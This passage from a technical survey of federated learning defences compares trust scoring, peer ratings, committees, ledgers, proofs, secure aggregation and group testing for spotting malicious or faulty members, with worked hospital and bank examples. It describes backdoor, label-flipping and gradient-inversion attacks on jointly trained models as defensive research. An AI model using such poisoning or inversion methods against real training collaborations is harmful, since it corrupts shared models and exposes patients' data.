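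In tuning runs of 20 rounds, the F1 score for detecting malicious members was 0.92. If 20 of the 100 members were malicious, a score of 0.92 could mean that anywhere from zero to three of the 80 honest members were wrongly flagged. Younesi and colleagues do not report a false-positive rate, so the actual number is unknown.

Younesi and colleagues argue that *FLARE* avoids penalising members with rare labels because its consistency score tracks how an update affects performance on held-out data. But the formula for that score only compares the member with its own past. This could still protect a member with rare labels that behaves consistently, but the anomaly score would count against it in every round. The paper lists protecting members with rare but valid data as future work.

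### Controllers that adjust the rules

All these mechanisms depend on constants that somebody has to choose, such as ρ, the step sizes and the threshold. Palit (2025), in *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks*, trains a neural network by trial and error to make some of these decisions. The network uses each update's direction, size and effect on test data, along with the evidence from earlier rounds, to raise, lower or leave unchanged the members' trust scores.

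The results were poor. Palit used ten members, five of which trained in each round, with 20% of them planting a backdoor. In the first round, the system had a 73% chance of ranking a malicious member as more suspicious than an honest one. By round 50, this had fallen to 50%, no better than guessing, and the backdoor worked 43% of the time. As in the test of FLDetector, the simulation chose new malicious members in every round, which may explain part of the decline. The controller also learns from a reward for penalising malicious members, so someone must know which members are malicious during training. A hospital network would have to train it on simulated attacks and hope that real faults look similar.

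*Agentic Trust Coordination for Federated Learning through Adaptive Thresholding* (Shepherd, Dagiuklas and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a controller with fixed rules. It classifies the state of training as normal, degraded or stabilising. In the degraded state, it adjusts the threshold and ρ and temporarily excludes members with low trust. As training stabilises, it relaxes both settings and gradually readmits the excluded members. Unlike Xu and Lyu's permanent removal, automatic readmission would give a wrongly excluded hospital a way back. However, Shepherd and colleagues have not yet run the experiments and describe only the results they expect.

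## Who does the judging

The mechanisms described so far work only if whoever calculates the scores is competent and honest. When the members are organisations, the judge may compete with those it scores. A bank that helps decide whether a rival's update is abnormal has a reason to say it is, and an honest judge can still flag a normal update by mistake.

The table compares four arrangements for a group of n members.

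| Arrangement | Who must see a member's individual update | Checks per round | With four members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A coordinator scores everyone | The coordinator | n | 4 |
| Members test the combined model and vote | No judge | n | 4 |
| Members rate one another | Every rater | n(n − 1) | 12 |
| A committee of k members judges each update and records the result on a shared ledger | The committee | nk | 8, if k = 2 |

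### A coordinator that scores everyone

Each member sends its update to the coordinator, which scores every update with the same formula, adjusts the members' reputations and combines the updates. Scoring takes little computation, because most signals need only a few passes over each update. The coordinator needs access to individual updates, and some methods also require it to hold data, such as the reference dataset in FLTrust.

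A coordinator who chooses the test data can influence which members look harmful, even when the scoring formula is fixed. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening* scores an update by how much it changes accuracy on a shared test set, compared with the other members' updates. If four updates change accuracy by +2, +1, +1 and −1 points, the last one has a robust z-score of −2.7. On a test set with more patients like that member's, the same update might score highest.

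Members can't easily check the coordinator's result. Suppose the coordinator tells the Swiss hospital that its update, +0.20, lies 0.09 from the group's median. If the coordinator also publishes the median, +0.11, the hospital can check the subtraction but not the median itself, because it hasn't seen the other three updates. A dishonest coordinator could invent the median or leave the hospital out. Witt, Heyer and colleagues (2022), in *Decentral and Incentivized Federated Learning Frameworks*, warn that a malicious server could exclude members at will or refuse to pay them.

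Every deployment that Kuo and colleagues heard about had a single trusted coordinator, so organisations apparently accept the risk of relying on one. The risk is much greater if one of the members runs the coordinator, since that member sees its rivals' updates and controls their scores. A neutral operator, such as a university, has less reason to cheat but can still make mistakes.

### Members that test the shared model

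Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, let members vote on the combined model instead of on each other's updates. Their aim is to detect backdoors. A round has four steps:

1. The coordinator sends the new combined model to a set of validating members, along with the models it accepted in recent rounds.
2. Each validator runs all these models on its own data. For every class, it measures how the error rates changed from one model to the next.
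3. If the latest change is unusual compared with the earlier ones, the validator votes to reject the new model.
4. If at least q validators vote to reject it, the coordinator discards the round and returns to the previous model.

The method relies on backdoors usually changing the error rates of one or a few classes, and on attackers being unable to check for this on data they don't have. Validators see only combined models, so the method also works with secure aggregation. It rejects rounds rather than members, so a false alarm never implicates a particular organisation, but it wastes everybody's work for that round.

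Andreina and colleagues tested this defence on CIFAR-10 with 100 simulated members, ten of which validated each round. In the main test, the model had already trained for 10,000 rounds. With 20 rounds of history and q = 5, the validators caught every backdoor attempt and wrongly rejected 2% to 3% of clean rounds. A coordinator that ran the same check alone, on its own data, wrongly rejected 11% to 19%. When the defence began at round 530 of a fresh run, it still caught nearly every attack, but false alarms are more likely while a model is unstable.

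The history of earlier models came to about 200 MB per validator. Organisations that validate every round would download it once and then need only the newest model.

The right value of q depends on how many validators may lie and how many honest ones may be mistaken. If m of n validators are dishonest, and a share r of the honest ones miss a poisoned model, then

m < q ≤ (1 − r)(n − m)

The number of votes needed to reject a model, q, must be larger than the number of dishonest validators, so that they can't reject a clean model by themselves. It must also be no larger than the number of honest validators who notice an attack, so that they can stop it. In the tests, up to half of the validators missed attacks designed to evade them. If two of ten validators are dishonest and half of the eight honest ones miss the attack, q must be 3 or 4, and the default of 5 would let the backdoor through.

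Andreina and colleagues estimate that with r = 0.5, ten validators can tolerate fewer than 3.33 dishonest ones (m < 3.33). But with three dishonest validators, q would have to be above 3 and at most 3.5, a range that contains no whole number. The condition also doesn't account for false alarms from honest validators, which add to the dishonest validators' votes.

In a group of four hospitals with one dishonest member, q must be at least 2, so one hospital's vote can't stop a round. The Swiss hospital may be the only one with enough cases to notice a backdoor that affects only severe heart disease, yet it is also the member that distance scores are most likely to flag.

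Members can instead judge each other's updates individually, which identifies the sender but shows every update to competitors. In *FIDELIS* (2025), every member examines every update, and the group uses an update only if more than half approve it. In a group of five, two colluding competitors could block a third member's update if one honest member also rejected it.

Testing updates on private data can also cause many false accusations. In VBFL, an earlier design, validators briefly retrain each update on their own data and vote on the change in accuracy. In *PoCQ*, Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026) tested VBFL on images of colon tissue divided among 20 simulated members. With evenly distributed data and no attackers, VBFL excluded 40% of honest updates. With uneven data, the published settings rejected almost every honest update. After they loosened the settings enough for training to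 continue, VBFL excluded 10%. These results come from a paper promoting a rival method, but biased test data would explain why the published settings failed on uneven data.

### When members rate one another

Members can also share opinions about each other, which allows *bad-mouthing*, or deliberately underrating a competitor. Suppose five banks rate one another from 0 to 1, and all five deserve 0.8. Banks D and E compete with C, so they both give C 0.1 and each other 1.

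| Rater | A | B | C | D | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.8 | – | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | – | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | – | 1.0 |
| E | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.0 | – |
| **Mean** | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| **Median** | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| **Weighted by the rater's own mean** | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

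C's weighted score is (0.80 × 0.8 + 0.80 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.1 + 0.85 × 0.1) / 3.30 = 0.44.

None of the three methods protects C. A median works when only a minority of raters lie, but D and E are half of C's four raters, so the median falls midway between 0.1 and 0.8. Weighting makes C's score slightly worse, because D and E have raised their own standing by rating each other highly.

Other situations give different results. C's marks below come from A, B, D and E, in that order.

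| Situation | C's marks | Mean | Median | Weighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D alone lies | 0.8, 0.8, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| D and E lie, but past misconduct has cut their standing to 0.2 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| D and E lie, and a neutral coordinator with a standing of 0.8 adds a mark of 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Nobody lies, but only B has the data to recognise C's value | 0.4, 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

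The median works only if most raters are honest, and weighting raters by reputation works only if the liars already have bad reputations. With the mean, every liar can lower the score, but B's well-informed opinion still has some influence when it doesn't affect the median.

The group can't tell from the other marks who is lying about C. A and B agree, as do D and E, and the two pairs give everyone else the same marks, except that the colluders praise each other. The group needs evidence beyond the ratings, such as C's updates.

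**EigenTrust** weights raters by their standing across a whole network. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed it for file sharing. They start with sᵢⱼ, the number of good downloads that peer i has had from peer j minus the number of bad ones. They set negative values to zero and rescale the rest, so that the trust each peer gives out adds up to 1:

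cᵢⱼ = max(sᵢⱼ, 0) / (the sum of max(sᵢₖ, 0) over all peers k)

A peer's global trust is the trust it receives, weighted by the global trust of those who give it:

tⱼ = c₁ⱼt₁ + c₂ⱼt₂ + … + cₙⱼtₙ

The calculation starts with equal trust for everyone and repeats until the values settle, which took fewer than ten passes for 1,000 peers. With the banks' marks in place of sᵢⱼ, C gets 12.5% of all trust, compared with 20% if everyone were honest. D and E get 22.1% each.

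Setting negative values to zero limits bad-mouthing, since the worst D can do to C is give it no trust. But C then looks the same as a bank that D has never dealt with. The shares are also relative, so five banks with 20% each could all be good or all be bad.

To break up groups whose members praise one another, Kamvar and colleagues reserve a share of all trust for peers that the network trusts from the start. If the banks reserve 20% for A and B, C gets 11.5%, compared with 16.7% if everyone were honest. C therefore loses 31% of its trust, compared with 38% without the reserve. The improvement is small because D and E still earn trust from the honest banks.

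In simulations where colluders made up 40% of the network, EigenTrust reduced bad downloads from 87% to about 10%. Those colluders supplied bad files, so honest peers had reason to distrust them. EigenTrust did worse against "malicious spies", which supplied good files and used the trust they earned to promote other attackers. Attackers had to supply about 400 good files to cause 5,000 bad downloads when they used spies, and over 1,000 when they didn't. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues also found that EigenTrust performs poorly when two kinds of malicious peers cooperate.

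D and E resemble the spies because their training is sound and they lie only in their ratings. Kamvar and colleagues assume that peers who are honest about their files will probably also rate honestly. That assumption is weak among competitors, so organisations should keep a member's reputation as a rater separate from its reputation for training.

**Subjective logic**, which *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* mentions as a basis for some federated reputation systems, represents uncertainty explicitly. An opinion has three parts that add up to 1: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. After r good experiences and s bad ones,

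b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

When A hears D's opinion of C, A multiplies D's belief and disbelief by its own belief in D as a rater, and adds the remainder to the uncertainty. Suppose D claims eight bad rounds and no good ones, so that its belief b is 0, its disbelief d is 0.8 and its uncertainty u is 0.2. If A's belief in D is 0.9, A's disbelief in C becomes 0.72 and its uncertainty 0.28. If A's belief in D is only 0.2, the figures are 0.16 and 0.84. C's beta reputation, b + u/2, is 0.14 in the first case and 0.42 in the second.

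A distrusted rater's accusation therefore mostly becomes uncertainty. But A still has to know how much to trust D. If D and E coordinate a lie and A adds up their claims as independent evidence, A counts the lie twice.

Direct measurements can limit the effect of ratings. *Multi-Factor Trust-Driven Secure Communication Model for Cloud-Based Digital Twins* (Saxena and Singh, 2026) takes the median or trimmed mean of peers' ratings, then caps the result at a score calculated from measured behaviour. The cap prevents colluders from raising a bad member's score above its measured one, but it can only lower a score, so it wouldn't help C. Organisations worried about false accusations would also need a floor, so that ratings alone could not push a member far below its measured score.

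Another problem is that their printed formula multiplies each rating by a credibility weight before taking the median. An honest positive rating of 0.8 with a weight of 0.5 therefore counts as 0.4, which looks like criticism.

### Calculating the same score everywhere

A group doesn't need members' opinions of one another if every member receives the same updates and applies the same formula. *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions* (Li, Bhujel and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a system, DFL-C, for settings such as robot swarms, where no stable coordinator exists. Members exchange updates directly and use a consensus protocol to agree on which ones to combine.

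When members exchange updates directly, one member can send different versions to different recipients, which is called *equivocation*. In DFL-C, each recipient passes on what it received, and the group accepts an update only if enough members confirm the same version. Digital signatures show who sent conflicting versions. A software fault might cause this kind of alarm, but unusual patients can't, because a hospital's data don't affect whether it sends everyone the same update.

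Li and colleagues call their scoring method dual-domain because it covers a member's behaviour in the consensus protocol as well as the quality of its updates. For an accepted update, the quality score is

q = C^α × T^(1−α)

C measures how close a member's update is to its nearest neighbours, and T measures how little the member's updates have changed over recent rounds. Both are at most 1. At α = 0.5, the value used in the tests, a specialist with C = 0.25 and T = 1 scores 0.5. If three other hospitals each score 0.8, the specialist has 17% of the total score, compared with an equal share of 25%. Its consistency partly offsets its distance from the others, but a hospital with constant label errors would benefit in the same way.

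The trust score is an exponential average that gives this share a weight of 20%. A member whose update misses the agreed set loses 20% of its score for that round, and an equivocator's score drops to zero. Li and colleagues call the equivocator's exclusion permanent, but their formula applies it only for a fixed number of rounds.

The protocol needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f faulty ones. A group of four or five can tolerate only one, so two dishonest banks out of five would exceed the limit. A group would need seven members to tolerate two.

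DFL-C classified 68% of clothing images correctly in a test with ten members, very uneven data (Dirichlet α = 0.3) and label-flipping attackers. BALANCE, an earlier method in which members combine updates only with their neighbours, averaged 55%, and its members' models ranged from 35% to 69%. Part of the gap probably arose because each BALANCE member received updates from only five others. Li and colleagues report accuracy and attack success, which don't show how much trust honest members with unusual data lost.

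All members see each other's updates in this design, which competitors may not accept. With up to 13 members, reaching agreement took tens of milliseconds for a small model and seconds to tens of seconds for larger ones. Li and colleagues call this delay minimal compared with training time, although training took only 3 to 10 seconds on their graphics processors. Hospitals that train for hours per round would hardly notice it.

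### Committees and ledgers

Committees reduce the number of members that see each update. Many designs record the committee's decisions on a *blockchain*, a shared ledger in which each block contains a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the previous one. If somebody alters an old entry, its block's hash no longer matches the one stored in the next block, and every member with a copy can detect the change. In 2022, Witt and colleagues reviewed 40 federated learning systems that combined ledgers with rewards and found none ready for production.

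*PoCQ* adds evidence that other members can check:

1. Each member publishes a hash of its update and the length of the update in each layer of the model, which is four numbers for the network in the tests. It can't change the update afterwards to resemble the others.
2. A public formula assigns four to six validators to each member, and the member sends them its update.
3. Each validator compares the update with the median of the others it holds. It votes to reject the update if at least two of the four lengths are below 0.1 or above 2.5 times the median, or if the cosine with the median direction is below −0.1.
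4. The validator publishes its vote with the numbers behind it, and the group weights the votes by the validators' reputations.

Anybody can recalculate the length test from the public record, and the group expels a validator whose vote contradicts the result. Checking the direction test requires the updates themselves, so if a rejected member challenges the result, the validator must disclose its own update and those of the other members it used for comparison. This is a serious drawback among competitors, because one bank's challenge could expose the update of another bank uninvolved in the dispute.

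Abed and colleagues tested groups of three, six and nine dishonest validators among 20 members. The checks removed every dishonest validator and no honest members. But these validators voted against everyone, and such votes are easy to disprove. A validator that rejected only one rival and published a false cosine would pass the public check unless that rival challenged it.

The scoring in *PoCQ* is lenient. With uneven data and no attackers, it excluded 0.5% of honest updates. Across five attack experiments, each with four attackers among 20 members, it suspended 4 of 80 honest members at some point, while VBFL suspended 25. It also suspended fewer attackers, 8 of 20 compared with 12 under VBFL, and caught at most 8% of the updates that attackers had designed to look normal. Organisations that rarely face attacks may still prefer this trade-off. The scoring adds about 8% to the time for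 a round, compared with 45% for VBFL.

Removing dishonest validators can give the remaining attackers more influence. In the hardest test, six dishonest validators joined four members that sent poisoned updates. *PoCQ* removed all six but also suspended four honest members, which left four attackers among ten active members. Accuracy fell to 68%, compared with 78% without an attack.

*DICE* (2026) makes the validators commit to their results as well. They first publish hashes and reveal the full results only after the group has agreed on a common fingerprint. This prevents a validator from waiting to see another's full result and copying it.

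*Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* leaves the judging to a central server or to a network of outside evaluators that record their results on a ledger. It assumes they judge honestly and treats collusion among them as out of scope, so its experiments test only the scoring rule.

The rule applies nearest-neighbour mixing, giving more weight to members with better reputations, and then keeps the 13 most central of 20 updates. Members gain reputation when it accepts their updates. In tests with six attackers that planted backdoors only during rounds 60 to 80, it caught 96% to 99% of malicious updates but also rejected 22% to 26% of honest ones. When attackers tried to ruin the model throughout training, it rejected fewer than 1% of honest updates. The difference probably arises because the rule, like Multi-Krum, accepts a fixed number of updates even in rounds without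 an attack. With no attackers at all, plain Multi-Krum wrongly rejected 35% of members, or 7 of 20. The new rule's reported rate was 19%, which is hard to reconcile with keeping 13 of 20 updates.

The paper's reputations come from a simulation that drew each accept or reject decision at random, using the measured error rates. Honest members ended with an average reputation of about 0.8 and attackers with about 0.1. But the simulation gave every honest member the same chance of rejection, so it could not reveal whether real rejections fall mainly on a few specialists. If they did, those specialists' reputations would be much lower than 0.8.

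### What a record or a proof can establish

A ledger can show who recorded a score, when they recorded it, and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the score was fair. If a committee wrongly marks the Swiss hospital as abnormal, members can add a correction but can't erase the original entry. For a few organisations that know one another, a signed file of scores, with a copy for every member, would give much the same assurance as a blockchain.

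A *zero-knowledge proof* goes further, because it can show that the coordinator calculated the scores correctly without revealing the updates:

1. Each member publishes a hash of its update, which fixes the update without disclosing it.
2. The group agrees on the scoring formula. If the formula uses test data, the coordinator publishes a hash of those too.
3. The coordinator calculates the scores and publishes them with a proof that the updates behind the hashes produce exactly these scores.
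4. Every member checks the proof, which usually takes little time.

The Swiss hospital could then confirm that 0.09 is the distance between its update and the median of all four, without seeing the other three. Producing a proof takes far more computing than the calculation it covers, so proofs are more practical for a few distances or cosines than for whole training runs. It takes less computing to accept the coordinator's results unless a member challenges them within a set period. SettleFL, a system for paying members, offers both options, but it assumes that somebody has already evaluated the contributions correctly, according to *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning*.

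The same paper describes VerifBFL, which extends proofs to members' training and the combination of their updates. Members can still poison their own data, because correct training on poisoned data passes the check. A proof of the Swiss hospital's score would likewise not show whether the 0.09 came from severe heart disease or from wrong labels.

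## Finding abnormal members when individual updates are hidden

This kind of proof hides a hospital's update from the other members, but the coordinator still sees it. Some organisations want to hide their updates from the coordinator too, because an update can reveal part of the data that produced it.

An attack called *gradient inversion* reconstructs a member's training data by trial and error. The attacker starts with a random image, calculates the update that a member would send after training on it, and adjusts the image over thousands of steps to bring that update closer to the member's real one. According to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), researchers have extended the attack to large batches of examples, to updates collected over several rounds, and to text.

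This risk has already affected a project by Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital in Sweden, which explored training a joint model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The pilot used no real personal data, according to *Decentraliserad AI inom hälso- och sjukvården* (2023) by IMY, the Swedish data protection authority. IMY concluded that a partner's model weights might contain sensitive information that gradient inversion could expose. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) reports that the project went no further as a result.

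Their own experiments suggest that the danger is smaller for images. With modern image models in their usual configurations, reconstruction appeared improbable even when the update came from a single image. Most of the researchers work for Scaleout Systems, a federated learning company, so they have an interest in finding that the risk is low. They excluded attackers who already know what the members' data typically look like. They also leave open whether the result applies to tables of patient records, which the Swedish project would have used.

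### What the coordinator can still see

Under secure aggregation, every pair of members agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One member adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the coordinator adds up the masked updates.

| Hospital | Update | Masks | Coordinator receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cleveland | +0.10 | +4 +7 −2 | +9.10 |
| Hungary | +0.12 | −4 +1 +6 | +3.12 |
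| Switzerland | +0.20 | −7 −1 −5 | −12.80 |
| Long Beach | +0.08 | +2 −6 +5 | +1.08 |
| **Total** | **+0.50** | **0** | **+0.50** |

Real systems draw the masks from such a wide range that a masked update looks completely random.

If Long Beach sends −2.00, the total becomes −1.58. The coordinator can tell that something is wrong, but it would get the same total if Cleveland had sent −1.98 instead. It can't calculate the distance, direction or size of any one member's update, compare two members' updates, or compare a member's update with its earlier ones. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) describes it as still unclear whether robust aggregation rules are compatible with existing secure aggregation, which mainly calculates sums. The coordinator can only use what members report about themselves, such as their loss, and tests of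 the combined model. The members' votes in *BaFFLe* are based on such tests, but they reject a whole round without identifying the abnormal member.

Secure aggregation also protects small groups less well. Members receive the new shared model and can often work out the total of the updates from it. If only two hospitals take part, each can subtract its own update from the total and get the other's exactly. Masks would therefore not have protected the two Swedish partners from each other. In a group of four, any three members can work out the fourth's update by pooling their own.

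### Group testing

Laboratories sometimes mix samples from several people and test the mixture, because a negative result clears everyone in it. Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2023), in *FedGT*, apply this idea to federated learning:

1. The coordinator assigns the members to overlapping groups.
2. Each group uses secure aggregation, so the coordinator sees one total per group.
3. The coordinator tests each group's combined model for signs of at least one faulty member.
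4. It *decodes* the results, which means working out which members' faults would best explain them. It then removes those members and combines the updates of the rest.

Their example has five members and two groups, {1, 2, 4} and {2, 3, 5}. If the tests are accurate, there are four possible results.

| Group {1, 2, 4} | Group {2, 3, 5} | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negative | Negative | Everyone is cleared |
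| Positive | Negative | 2, 3 and 5 are cleared; 1, 4 or both are faulty |
| Negative | Positive | 1, 2 and 4 are cleared; 3, 5 or both are faulty |
| Positive | Positive | Nobody is cleared, and FedGT flags all five |

When only {1, 2, 4} tests positive, the coordinator can't tell members 1 and 4 apart, because both belong only to this group. If each member independently has a 20% chance of being faulty, there is an 89% chance that only one of the two is faulty, in which case flagging both would accuse an honest member.

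When both groups test positive, a fault at member 2 alone would explain both results. Under the same assumption, the probability of being faulty is 66% for member 2 and 32% for each of the others. A coordinator that can wait would do better to contact member 2 first than to flag all five.

Using smaller groups makes it possible to locate a fault more precisely, but it hides the members less well. In the example, the coordinator can't isolate fewer than three members by adding or subtracting the two group totals. But if all five members pass and the coordinator then combines all their updates, it can subtract the total for {1, 2, 4} to get the sum of the updates from members 3 and 5.

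The four heart-disease hospitals could use three pairs: Cleveland and Hungary, Hungary and Switzerland, and Switzerland and Long Beach. Each hospital belongs to a different combination of pairs, so accurate tests of the pairs would identify a single faulty hospital. But each sum would contain only two updates. If Cleveland ran the coordinator, it could subtract its own update from the first pair's sum to get Hungary's, then work out Switzerland's and Long Beach's in the same way.

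Grouping doesn't prevent an honest specialist from being flagged either. When all four hospitals are honest, the pairs' averages are 0.11, 0.16 and 0.14. The two highest belong to the pairs that include the Swiss hospital, so a distance-based test would still flag it.

### FedGT with 15 members

In the main experiments, Xhemrishi and colleagues put 15 members into eight groups of four. No combination of the group totals isolates fewer than four members, so each member's update is as well hidden as under ordinary secure aggregation among four. The coordinator ran the group tests only once, in the fifth round for the two datasets below, and that round required about twice the usual communication.

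The coordinator used 100 labelled examples to measure each group's performance, and summarised part of each group's model as a single number. It clustered the groups on these two figures, then declared the groups in the best-performing cluster negative and all others positive. At least one group therefore always tests negative, even if every group contains an attacker. In practice, this rules out the all-positive result for which FedGT flags every member, and an attacker in the least damaged group would pass.

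Xhemrishi and colleagues tried two ways of decoding. The *count version* estimates how many members are faulty and flags that many, starting with the most suspicious. The *threshold version* flags every member whose suspicion score exceeds a limit.

The attackers labelled horses as deer in CIFAR-10, and melanomas as harmless moles in the skin-lesion images. The CIFAR-10 data were evenly distributed, but the skin-lesion data came from six imaging systems and differed a lot between members. All figures are percentages, and accuracy on skin lesions is the average across diagnoses.

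| | No defence | Geometric median | FedGT, count | FedGT, threshold | Only real attackers removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, no attackers: accuracy | 81.7 | 81.9 | 81.5 | 81.2 | – |
| CIFAR-10, five attackers: accuracy | 78.1 | 79.7 | 79.5 | 76.5 | 80.5 |
| Horses misread as deer | 38.4 | 25.2 | 18.6 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| Skin, no attackers: accuracy | 63.3 | 65.0 | 62.9 | 60.7 | – |
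| Melanomas misread as moles | 25.9 | 21.7 | 16.1 | 15.9 | – |
| Skin, five attackers: accuracy | 60.3 | 61.7 | 61.4 | 54.9 | 61.0 |
| Melanomas misread as moles | 38.7 | 38.5 | 22.7 | 17.7 | 20.0 |

On CIFAR-10, the threshold version stopped the attack almost as well as removing exactly the five attackers, but its accuracy was 4 points lower. On skin lesions, the same comparison showed a 6-point loss. Xhemrishi and colleagues attribute this to false alarms, which do more damage when members' data differ.

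FedGT also removed honest members when there were no attackers. Two of the 15 members had such extreme data that their models favoured certain diagnoses, and Xhemrishi and colleagues explain that FedGT may identify such members as malicious. In the attack-free run on skin lesions, the removals reduced the share of melanomas misread as moles from 26% to 16%, but lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points in the count version and 2.6 in the threshold version. In another attack-free run, where the coordinator judged groups by their accuracy across all diagnoses, the removals raised accuracy from 61.9% to 62.7%. These are single runs, so small differences mean little.

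The settings for the skin-lesion test made such accusations almost inevitable. They nearly always split the groups into two or more clusters, so at least one group tested positive. Once any group tests positive, the count version's formula can't return an estimate of zero, so it flags at least one member even if all 15 are honest.

More accurate group tests might not solve the problem. Xhemrishi and colleagues also calculated the threshold version's errors for different rates of wrong test results. With five faulty members and 5% of tests wrong, their figures imply that it misjudges between four and five of the 15 members, counting both missed attackers and false accusations. Reducing the share of wrong tests to 1% made no difference, which suggests that most mistakes come from the limited number of groups. The method can give false accusations more weight, and they recommend keeping the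 rate of false accusations low when members' data differ, but they weighted both errors equally in the experiments.

### Quality Inference

Another way to recover evidence is to watch how the shared model improves when different members take part. Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (2020), in *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, assume that a random subset of members trains in each round. The coordinator knows who took part and uses test data to measure how much accuracy changed. It then applies three rules:

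- If a round improves the model more than the previous round did, everyone who took part gains a point.
- If a round improves the model less than the following round does, everyone who took part loses a point.
- If a round makes the model worse, everyone who took part loses a point.

Suppose A and B raise accuracy by 2 points in the first round, A and C raise it by 3 in the second, and B and D lower it by 0.5 in the third. The scores of A and C rise by 1 for the second round, those of A and B fall by 1 for the first, and those of B and D fall by 1 for the third. The final scores are +1 for C, 0 for A, −1 for D and −2 for B.

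Over 100 rounds with five members, a single attacker that reversed its updates ended with a score 23 to 27 points below the honest members' average. With 100 members, the gap was only 1.4 to 5.0 points. Free-riders were harder to find, and in one of four tests with 25 members, a free-rider scored the same as the honest members. All the members' data came from the same distribution, so the experiments don't show how an honest member with specialised data would score.

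Pejó and colleagues regard the method mainly as a privacy leak, because it reveals the quality of a member's data despite secure aggregation. One remedy they suggest is to have every member take part in every round. Organisations usually do this anyway, so the original method would give them all the same score and would not work.

### *Detect & Score*

*Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo, 2025) solves this problem by combining the two methods. All members train in every round, and the coordinator applies Quality Inference to FedGT's overlapping groups. With eight groups, it can make 56 comparisons within a round, counting each pair in both directions, and it can make more by using groups from the rounds before and after. It also changes the groups according to a fixed plan, because testing the same groups repeatedly brought no improvement.

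The study measures detection by the F1 score, which is calculated from precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect F1 score is 1. With three attackers, a coordinator that flags two of them and nobody else has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.67 and an F1 score of 0.80. If it flags all three along with one or two honest members, its F1 score is also about 0.80, so the score alone doesn't show how many honest members the coordinator flagged.

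The experiments used 15 members, 20 rounds and attackers that shifted all their labels by one class. The comparison method, cosine similarity, measured how closely each member's visible update matched the combined one. The table gives average F1 scores from ten runs. "Unequal" means a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5.

| Data | Method | 1 attacker | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, equal | Quality Inference, many rounds | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
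| | FedGT, many rounds | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| | FedGT, best single round | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| | Cosine, visible updates | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, unequal | Quality Inference, many rounds | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| | FedGT, many rounds | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| | FedGT, best single round | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| | Cosine, visible updates | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
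| Skin lesions | Quality Inference, many rounds | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| | FedGT, many rounds | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| | FedGT, best single round | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| | Cosine, visible updates | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.68 |

As a baseline for these scores, a coordinator that flagged all 15 members would score 0.13 with one attacker, 0.33 with three, 0.50 with five and 0.64 with seven. FedGT did no better than this baseline on unequal data with five attackers, even after many rounds, and did worse on skin lesion data with seven. Quality Inference stayed well above the baseline throughout.

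Quality Inference beat cosine similarity on the unequal CIFAR-10 data, even though it used only group totals. It uses test data to measure whether updates help, while cosine similarity measures how unusual they are. The result therefore supports testing performance when members differ. It doesn't show that hiding updates has no disadvantage, because a coordinator who could see the updates could run the same performance test on each member directly.

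Quality Inference is also better suited to building a reputation, because it grades members instead of only separating attackers from the rest. When members had different shares of wrong labels, its ranking correlated with the true order at 0.94 on equal data and 0.68 on skin lesions, compared with 0.76 and 0.30 for FedGT.

Repeated testing may weaken privacy. Eight group totals can't determine 15 separate updates, but two rounds with different groups produce 16 totals. Late in training, a member's model hardly changes between rounds, so the coordinator might combine the totals to estimate individual models. *Detect & Score* acknowledges that privacy may deteriorate and leaves designing safer groups as an open problem. It also reports no test without attackers, so its scores don't show how often the method would accuse someone when every member is honest.

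### Proofs that an update stays within bounds

Members can also use zero-knowledge proofs to show that their hidden updates meet a condition. In *RoFL*, by Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), each member proves that the norm of its update does not exceed a set limit. The coordinator learns that the update passed but not what it contains. If the proof fails, the coordinator discards the update and flags the member.

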